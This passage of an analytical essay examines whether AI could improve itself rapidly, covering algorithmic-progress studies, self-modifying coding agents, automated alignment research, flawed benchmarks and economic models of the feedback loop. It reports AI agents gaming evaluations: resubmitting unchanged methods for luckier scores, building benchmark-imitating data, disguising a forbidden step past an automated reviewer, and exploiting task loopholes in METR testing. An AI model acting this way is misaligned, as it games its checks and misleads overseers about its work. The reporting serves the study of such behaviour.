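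On these figures, two changes account for 88% of the progress. This is far from Hanson's picture of thousands of small insights, but the total is very uncertain. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper with a total of over 20,000, criticises the estimate for extrapolating results from small models across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues report that making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger changes the total to 485 or 35,860, even with the curve fixed at a point inside the range they measured. Fixing the curve differently gives a range from 17 to over two million. They also acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better if researchers had spent years tuning them, as they have with transformers. The two large changes still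 account for most of the progress across these variations, so the evidence that progress was concentrated in them is stronger than the evidence for the total.

Counting the transformer as one change also favours Yudkowsky's side. Its designers combined attention, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, with several other techniques that earlier networks had used. Older researchers could fairly call it a rearrangement of existing ideas, as Hanson's third reason would predict. But a rearrangement can still bring a several-hundredfold gain, so the age of its parts is a poor guide to its value.

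*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers, who have been buying more computing power every year, may have looked for algorithms that benefit from it. If computing power had stayed fixed, they might have found more algorithms that help small models. The concentration would then partly reflect what developers were searching for.

### A smooth curve from one idea

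Before these experiments, the shape of progress seemed to support Hanson. Katja Grace's 2013 study, quoted in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), covered several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and other problems. Algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware, and the improvements were mostly incremental, forming fairly smooth curves. A smooth curve suggests a steady supply of small ideas.

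But a single idea can also produce steady apparent progress in algorithms. Computation in notable training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with it. A series of ever larger models with the same modern design therefore seems to improve its algorithms by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, even if nobody changes the algorithm. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models show a constant twofold saving in computation. The difference comes from the choice of baseline, as it did with the engineer's machine. Both figures are correct, but a developer today can use only the second to judge whether people are still finding new ideas.

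Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes this pattern as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress won't work unless they also limit computing power. If a known design already contains the gains, a developer can get more of them just by training a larger model.

### Better text

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments couldn't measure the effect of better data. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han varied the data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They took a published model design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models using different combinations of design and text. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The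 two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. Adding an effect for the design to an effect for the text explained 88% of the variation in scores.

This is compatible with the earlier result. The comparison starts from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest step in the table. For the years since GPT-2, the experiment gives more support to Hanson, who said in 2011 that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to vast content and computing power.

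Improvements in data are less clearly the result of many small insights. Some of the work is detailed, such as collecting text from more sources and removing duplicates. But in one newer technique, developers train a program to predict which pages will improve a model, then use it to filter the whole web. This general method improves the data on many subjects at once. Another general method is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites a smaller model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities while using 3% of the computation that went into training the larger model, although the larger model had to be trained first.

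Patel and Han warn that their models were very small. A small model has little capacity, so it has to learn from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. They also think the main value of new designs was to make very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. A comparison at small sizes would miss most of that value.

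Some of the gains from data also depend on which tasks people count. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Qwen3, trained on large amounts of artificial maths, code and multiple-choice questions, with the older Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would do better on questions about obscure internet forums from 2008. Nobody tests for that, so Qwen3 scores higher on every published measure.

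### How the predictions turned out

Hanson was right about the importance of computing power. The computation used in training grew by about seven orders of magnitude, according to the same research that put the gain from algorithms at a little over four. He was also right about the importance of content, but wrong about how machines would acquire it. Lenat's staff entered facts into CYC by hand for decades, and it never learned quickly. Language models got much more from reading the web. Hanson had allowed for this in 2011, writing that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

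His claim that there is no single place to improve intelligence has held up much less well. Language models learned translation, law and programming from the same general training, and changes to the network or the training improved all three. Such a network may well contain thousands of modules, but a single procedure produced most of them, even if developers now add some specialised training.

Yudkowsky was right that a general change to the architecture could still bring large gains. The best example is the transformer, which researchers at Google published six years after the debate. But it didn't have the effects that the 2011 scenario required. It gave no team a lasting lead over the rest of the world, because publication let other companies use it too. It also didn't let a system with very little knowledge learn everything in a few weeks. Its largest benefits appeared only when developers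 combined it with huge amounts of text and computation.

None of this shows what is still undiscovered. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments cover changes up to 2023, so they leave out most of the progress from training models to reason at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this training improved models as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training computation would have, although the models also cost more to run. The scenario in the 2011 debate involved insights that only a rebuilt mind could use, and we can't learn much about those from a record of human discoveries.

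The record suggests that such insights would be hard to recognise without much compute. In the smallest models, all the tested changes together, including the move to the transformer, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of eight. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some designs could also do worse than existing ones in small models but better in large ones. A human or AI researcher who screened every new idea on a small model would discard those designs.

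## How a self-improving system decides that a change is better

A researcher who tries every idea on a small model has chosen a test of what counts as an improvement, and a self-improving system needs one too. The system proposes a change, tests it, keeps or discards it, and starts again from the version it kept. The test must show which of two versions is better, but this doesn't require a general theory of betterness. The baker improved her method without one, by comparing loaves. The system will improve only at what the test measures and at anything that happens to improve along with it.

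### Proof before every change

The strictest test is a proof. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a routine that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms, which are statements it may assume. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever its designers know about its surroundings, and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

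The search routine tries out possible rewrites, and for each one it looks for a proof that:

utility of making this rewrite now > utility of leaving the program as it is

If the machine leaves its program as it is, it continues to search, so the value of leaving the program unchanged already includes any better rewrite that the search might find later. The machine therefore won't make a small improvement now if waiting for a larger one would be worth more. Its changes, which Schmidhuber calls globally optimal, are optimal only relative to the utility function and axioms that someone gave it.

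Some proofs would be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof search and takes a moment to carry out, the machine can show that it is worthwhile without calculating either utility exactly. The machine can also rewrite the proof search. It can replace its utility function too, but only if the replacement is better according to the old one, much as Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to keep its goal. An improvement by this standard needn't make the machine more intelligent. If the greatest reward comes from pressing one lever for ever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof search.

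Schmidhuber also describes a version of the Gödel machine that accepts any change it can prove will not make things worse. Chang's tea drinker ended up with a worse tea by following a similar rule. The machine avoids her problem because its utility is a single number, so any option is better than, worse than or equal to another, and never on a par with it in Chang's sense.

Proof is impractical. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements. It must also ignore those whose proofs are too long for its time and memory. The most serious difficulty for today's systems is that nobody has axioms from which to derive how a large neural network will behave. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a program that writes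 code. The effect of even a seemingly useful tool depends on how developers trained the underlying model, and a tool that suits one setup may hinder the program in another.

### Trial and error

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with an experiment. It begins with one coding agent, a language model plus ordinary code that gives the model instructions and only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, an agent reads the records of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.

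The system archives every version that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. It picks the next parents from the whole archive, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring. On SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix problems in real software projects, the line that led to the best agent included two versions that scored lower than their parents, so a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have ended that line.

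After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were modest, such as letting the agent edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or having it attempt a task several times and pick the best attempt. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change. Its gains came early and soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements.

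The Polyglot result also shows that choosing winners by their scores can overstate the improvement. On the 50 tasks the system used to choose between versions, the success rate rose from 14% to 38%. The same agent reached only 30.7% on the full benchmark, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. With 50 tasks, chance can easily move a score by six or seven points, and the top scorer among dozens of versions is likely to have had some luck.

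People supplied the benchmark, the language model and the rules for running the archive, and the system couldn't change any of them. They also assumed that an agent that scores better at coding is better at improving itself, since changing one's own code is a coding task. This assumption is reasonable, but an agent might score well and still have poor descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of such work, describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search with a measure for a whole clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. Other systems, mentioned in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, but they still need something to score the results.

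### When the score is the goal

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a similar loop to improve programs other than itself. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each program. A language model then alters some of the better programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system runs and ranks the new versions and stores only the best correct ones. The system also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the evaluator determining which programs are fit.

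AlphaEvolve has found new mathematical constructions and algorithms that are provably correct. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists other uses, including scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication. Faster matrix multiplication is a step towards self-improvement, because neural networks spend most of their computation on it. An open system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach also works outside Google.

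A self-improving system needs a held-out test, meaning one that it never optimises against, when its score is supposed to show how well it will do on other cases. The bugs in SWE-bench matter because they resemble other bugs that people want fixed, so a system that optimises against them should be tested on different ones. Data-centre scheduling also needs a held-out test, since a schedule that suits last month's jobs may not suit next month's. But if a mathematician wants to place 20 points in a square as far apart as possible, and the evaluator measures the distances correctly, no held-out test is needed because the best-scoring arrangement is what she asked for.

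Even a mathematical evaluator can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and reward schemes that would guide it to valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear only when they saw what the system produced.

### Precise targets

Systems can make very fast progress when the target is precise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives each new Claude model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. Without the checks, a program that did nothing would score best. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to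 eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

These scores depend on the baseline, as optimisation power does. If the starting code had contained another easily fixed fault that doubled its running time, the same finished programs would have scored 6 and 104. Anthropic warns that the multiples aren't real-world gains in training speed, and considers it more informative to compare models with each other or with a person.

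Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tried the same approach on a messier problem. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research and proposed ways to train the behaviour out. Each attempt was limited to about half an hour of training on one processor, and the agents could see one another's results. The search lasted up to 48 hours.

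Each agent tried to raise its results on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. Suppose one method closes 90%, 90% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks, and another closes 50% on each. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 60% to 50%, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 50% to 20%. They chose the geometric mean because they wanted methods that improve every benchmark. They also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

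The winning methods closed from 26% of the combined gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a stated goal instead of doing what the user wants. For all ten behaviours, the top method also did better than the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers then used the held-out results to pick one leading method for each behaviour, and tested it with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than no training in almost every comparison. These results are cleaner evidence than the benchmark scores because the researchers had not used Petri to select any of the methods.

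Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours the ideas covered. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

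Some agents tried to exploit this kind of luck. A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two thirds of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data that imitated the benchmarks, or disguised a forbidden step to get it past an automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result.

### Questions without a score

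*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies work for which nobody could write an evaluator. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They gave them a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and rejected both.

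The agents completed all the engineering. They repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and began with hypotheses close to the authors' own. But they dropped those hypotheses after trying them on small or artificial datasets, and settled for weak negative findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after 5. The agents proposed and tested ideas quickly, but their tests were too weak to distinguish a bad idea from a good one that needed more work.

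The agents also had AI reviewers, which could in principle have served as an evaluator. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. It noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found most damaging, but listed them among minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims. An agent also can't tell from ten "weak reject" verdicts in a row whether the fifth draft was better than the fourth, so the verdicts give it little guidance for improving the draft.

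Kirgis and colleagues think that a reliable automatic judge of research could lead to quick progress, because developers could train models against it. They can't tell whether these reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about both.

The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways. A larger uncertainty, which Kirgis and colleagues raise, is how much of AI development consists of open questions and how much of raising well-specified scores. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and comes from developers enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, systems that need precise tests could still do most AI development.

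Anthropic also reports that Claude's research judgement is improving. It found 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong choice, and had various models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how each session ended, judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

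Using human experts to judge whether a change is better creates a different problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if agents optimise for work that passes human review, their remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

### When the test is wrong

A precise test can also be inaccurate. The Darwin Gödel Machine used SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench from which people had removed tasks they thought unsolvable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warned that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have been trained on its problems or answers. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later that year OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the newer benchmark's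 tasks were broken too.

Many of the faults came from turning real software projects into test questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading, and reports that the analysis company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, in some cases because the tests required the exact names that the original programmers had used.

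Faults like these can make a self-improving system keep the wrong version. Suppose correct work fails on 30 of 100 tasks. One version solves the other 70 and scores 70. Another solves only 65 of those but has memorised the expected answers to 10 of the faulty tasks, so it scores 75. A system that selects by score will keep the second version.

Contamination is unlikely to explain all of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50%, because the first and last agents used the same language model. Both could draw on anything the model had memorised, though better tools may have helped the last agent use it.

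Sometimes the tasks are sound and people disagree about what counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected cheating, such as the use of loopholes, more often than for any public model it had tested with the same setup. R&D World gives the results of treating the cheating in three ways:

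| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide range in the middle row. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. But a self-improving system that counted cheating as success would favour versions that cheat.

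People can't easily correct such mistakes by watching the system work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research group Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read them often came away with wrong impressions. Models told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly, and the scores often didn't capture the intent of the task.

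### Gains outside the chosen test

Even a sound test covers only a sample of what people want, so it matters whether gains carry over to other tasks. Zhang and colleagues tried their best agent from each benchmark on the other one:

| Benchmark used for improvement | Benchmark used for testing | First agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
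| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |

Improving the system on SWE-bench raised its Polyglot score by 14.7 points, nearly 90% of the gain from working on Polyglot directly. Improving it on Polyglot raised its SWE-bench score by 4.5 points, 15% of the 30-point gain from working on SWE-bench directly. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence of general skill, but the second is weak evidence. One possible reason for the difference is that SWE-bench tasks can require changes to several files, while most Polyglot tasks involve writing one file. Tools that help with SWE-bench may therefore also help with Polyglot, but not the reverse.

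The improvements also carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 23% and 33%.

Chen and colleagues found that their agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents raised their score on a single benchmark instead of several, the result didn't generalise. Using varied tests therefore seems to matter, as it does when we judge whether Kasparov or Deep Blue is more intelligent.

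An earlier Anthropic project had less success with transfer. Agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its supervisor. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week. But the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. In its technical account of the project, Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from finding and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can optimise without overfitting. Agents overfit when they fit the test's peculiarities instead of the real goal.

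Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to recursive self-improvement, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best attempt had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. However, the 65% comes from Petri, which Sonnet 5 was trying to score well on in this experiment, so the comparison provides no independent check.

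All these transfers are between fairly similar tasks, such as two kinds of coding or the same behaviour in a larger model. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, skill at engineering did not carry over to choosing and answering research questions. Their main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that found successful training methods for Chen and colleagues. But only the agents in Chen and colleagues' study received a score after every attempt that showed whether they had made progress. Those agents also had an easier goal, beating an untrained model rather than writing a publishable paper, and their half-hour experiments allowed far more attempts.

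## Whether gains in research ability feed on themselves

If the Darwin Gödel Machine had raised its score by only one point in another 80 rounds, it would have been like the baker, who had little left to gain after the scale and the notebook. A system that improves itself can cause an intelligence explosion only if each gain helps enough with the next one to make up for the easy improvements running out. The second half of the fifth claim is that an AI could keep making gains like these.

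In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, to explain the issue. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of them came late, from the further breakdown of split atoms, and this slowed the growth. Without the delay, the neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The speed of growth therefore depends on the length of each cycle as well as on k.

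Yudkowsky uses k to separate three views about AI, though he doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium. On the first, each equal step in performance takes several times as much computing power as the step before, so k is below 1 and AI progress fizzles out. On the second, which he attributes roughly to Hanson, k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the rate of growth. On the third, his own, k is well above 1 and the cycles are short.

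His main reason, as in 2008, is that people could never use the gains from farming, science or computers to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could buy more hardware and rewrite its own algorithms. He adds that human evolution doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more selection for each large gain in intelligence. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, for example, did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He admits that this argument is greatly oversimplified. It also depends on treating the two steps as about equal in size.

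### Tools that improve tools

Hanson invented the company UberTool to show how much one must assume in a story where gains in research ability feed on themselves. In the chapters reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he says that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Sometimes tools aid each other in a circle, and if the circle is short and the aid is strong, they may all improve quickly together. Hanson thinks these bursts usually end soon, and that at most three in history changed the growth rate of the world economy.

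Hanson uses Engelbart's team as a test case because it had nearly everything the story of self-reinforcing gains requires, including a leader who knew roughly what the best tools would look like. Engelbart never suggested that the team might take over the world, and it didn't come close. Hanson asks why anyone should expect more from a small team of AI minds.

In his reply, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", Yudkowsky argues that a mouse speeds up some parts of a programmer's work but doesn't improve the programmer's thinking, which is most of the work. Kaj Sotala illustrates the point in his summary of the debate: a 50% improvement in something that makes up 5% of performance raises the total by 2.5%, while the same improvement in something that makes up half of performance raises it by 25%.

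The difference is larger when each round's gains have to produce the next round's. For the second round to match the first, both teams must improve their tools by another 50%, but a team that has become 25% better has ten times as much extra ability to do this as one that has become 2.5% better. Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence about loops that pass through a small part of the work, but weaker evidence about an AI that does most of the work itself. This comparison doesn't show that the AI's loop would be strong enough to sustain itself.

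### A model of the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* starts from a standard economic model of research, published by Charles Jones in 1995. If A is the level of a technology and L is the amount of research effort, then in suitable units:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which the technology improves. The exponent λ measures how much this speed increases with effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If λ is lower, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling the effort less than doubles the speed. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

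In fields from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that ideas do get harder to find, so that steady growth requires more and more researchers. But those researchers were people, and a better tractor did not produce more of them. Suppose instead that A is the capability of an AI that does all the research, so that effort rises in step with capability. Replacing L with A gives:

dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

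Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With β at 1, and a first doubling that takes one year, the results are:

| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | about 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 years |
| 0.8 | about 1.15 times | 20.2 years |

In the top row, an endless series of doublings would take only 7.7 years, so capability would become infinite by then. That is physically impossible, so the model must stop being true before then. In the bottom row, progress never stops, but the tenth doubling takes about three and a half years.

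Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But the machine in the bottom row keeps designing better machines for ever without causing one. Ideas get harder to find equally fast in all three rows, so that alone doesn't rule out an explosion. Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, and the definition of intelligence doesn't determine whether it is.

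*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls growth "self-sustaining acceleration" if it speeds up with no increase in outside inputs, such as people and computers, and uses "intelligence explosion" only for capability that becomes infinite in a finite time. It avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it in different senses, according to a note by METR (2026), where two of the co-authors work. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, others mean feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others mean research with no people involved. In the table, all three machines improve themselves without people, but only the one in the top row grows faster than exponentially.

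### Waiting for experiments

In the model, research needs only thinking, but AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its products. Most of the rest went into experiments.

Suppose that thinking and experiments matter equally, so that doubling both doubles the research effort, while doubling only one multiplies it by the square root of two. If an AI gets cleverer but the number of experiments stays the same, the effective λ halves. A λ of 1.2 becomes 0.6, and each doubling of the AI's ability takes about 1.3 times as long as the last instead of 0.87 times. So a shortage of computers for experiments could turn an acceleration into a slowdown, even for an equally clever AI.

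The real limit might be looser or tighter than this. Better researchers can learn more from each experiment and avoid pointless ones. But if experiments have to grow with the models they study, each will need more computing power than the last. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well AI companies can substitute between computing power and research labour, but their results were inconclusive.

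An AI may also be good at only some parts of the research. Suppose training a model has two steps that each take 50 hours, and the AI makes one of them 100 times faster. The total falls from 100 hours to 50.5. Progress on that step would look impressive for a while, but training would become not quite twice as fast unless somebody improved the other step. Some steps also have a limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

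Companies can loosen the limit on computing power by buying more of it, which creates another loop. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3 times a year. But this loop is slower than changing software because it requires building factories and data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Yudkowsky's fast scenario requires large gains that don't have to wait for new chip factories.

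### Choosing the scale

A doubling of capability has to be a doubling on some scale. METR's scale is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a programmer, and progress on it has been roughly exponential. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists estimates of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, three hours for GPT-5, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours.

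Models have gained a roughly steady number of points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. This is compatible with exponential growth in their time horizons, because a model's index score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well. Each equal gain on the index goes with multiplying the horizon by about the same factor, so a steady rise on the index corresponds to a curve in time horizons that gets steeper every year.

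OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes a third scale for comparing models, log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't trained on. By the company's own figures, this fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a large improvement. Over that period, the time horizon grew from four minutes to about six hours. Perplexity doesn't reflect this growth because it measures only the results of the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and not of the later training in how to reason. A change in how the models divide text into pieces may also have distorted the comparison.

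Whether gains fizzle out or take off can depend on the scale used to measure them. Suppose that successive versions of a system fail on one task in 2, one in 4, one in 8 and one in 16. Their success rates are 50%, 75%, 87.5% and about 94%, so each gain is half the size of the last. But the average number of tasks per failure doubles each time. The fourth version may be a large improvement for a user who needs a hundred correct steps in a row, even if a user who needs one correct answer hardly notices the difference.

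Part of the question doesn't depend on the scale used for capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a loop in which better algorithms raise capability, and capability raises research effort. If someone relabels every point of capability as ten points, a given improvement in algorithms will add ten times as many points, but each point will add a tenth as much effort, so the strength of the whole loop stays the same. Researchers can measure progress in algorithms by how much computation a fixed result needs, and computation has a natural unit. For example, the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Whether that fall speeds up is a question of fact on any capability scale, though the answer may differ for another result.

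### A capacity that amplifies itself

The philosopher David Chalmers states the argument without measuring intelligence. His version requires a capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it can create a system with more still. That capacity must also go along with others that people care about, such as the ability to cure diseases or to cause human extinction. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate for the self-amplifying capacity. Nobody then has to decide whether this skill counts as intelligence, or whether the resulting system is intelligent in every respect.

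Chalmers avoids the double meaning of "intelligence" that Bostrom's critic complained of by making separate, testable assumptions about the skill that grows and about what else the machine can do. His "proportionality thesis", which Yudkowsky quotes, is that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If the increases shrink instead, the series may level off before reaching anything important. The thesis still needs a scale that defines when two increases are equal, but the machine's other capacities can provide a check that doesn't depend on how anyone measures research skill, such as whether it has cured a disease.

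David Thorstad has argued that philosophers have given far too little support for the claim that such growth would last. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, and that the slowest necessary part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. He adds that physical resources are limited and that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest increases in performance.

The last objection partly depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess programs have gained rating points at a steady rate while computers became exponentially faster, but chess ratings are logarithmic, since each 400 points multiplies the expected odds against a given opponent by ten. The objections about ideas and slow parts, which correspond to β and to the shortage of experiments, are stronger. They show that an explosion doesn't follow from self-improvement, though not that λ is less than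 β. Thorstad's main complaint is about the burden of proof, and it is fair to ask people who expect sustained acceleration for evidence that the returns will hold up.

The second half of Chalmers's argument is also open to doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which produces most of the value in the economy. Recursive self-improvement requires only narrow capability, so AI research, mathematics and programming could accelerate while messier work progressed slowly because it needed data that nobody had collected. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, questions the common assumption that general superintelligence would come soon after companies automate AI research. He argues that a system can't get good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that for many problems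 the only source is slow contact with the real world.

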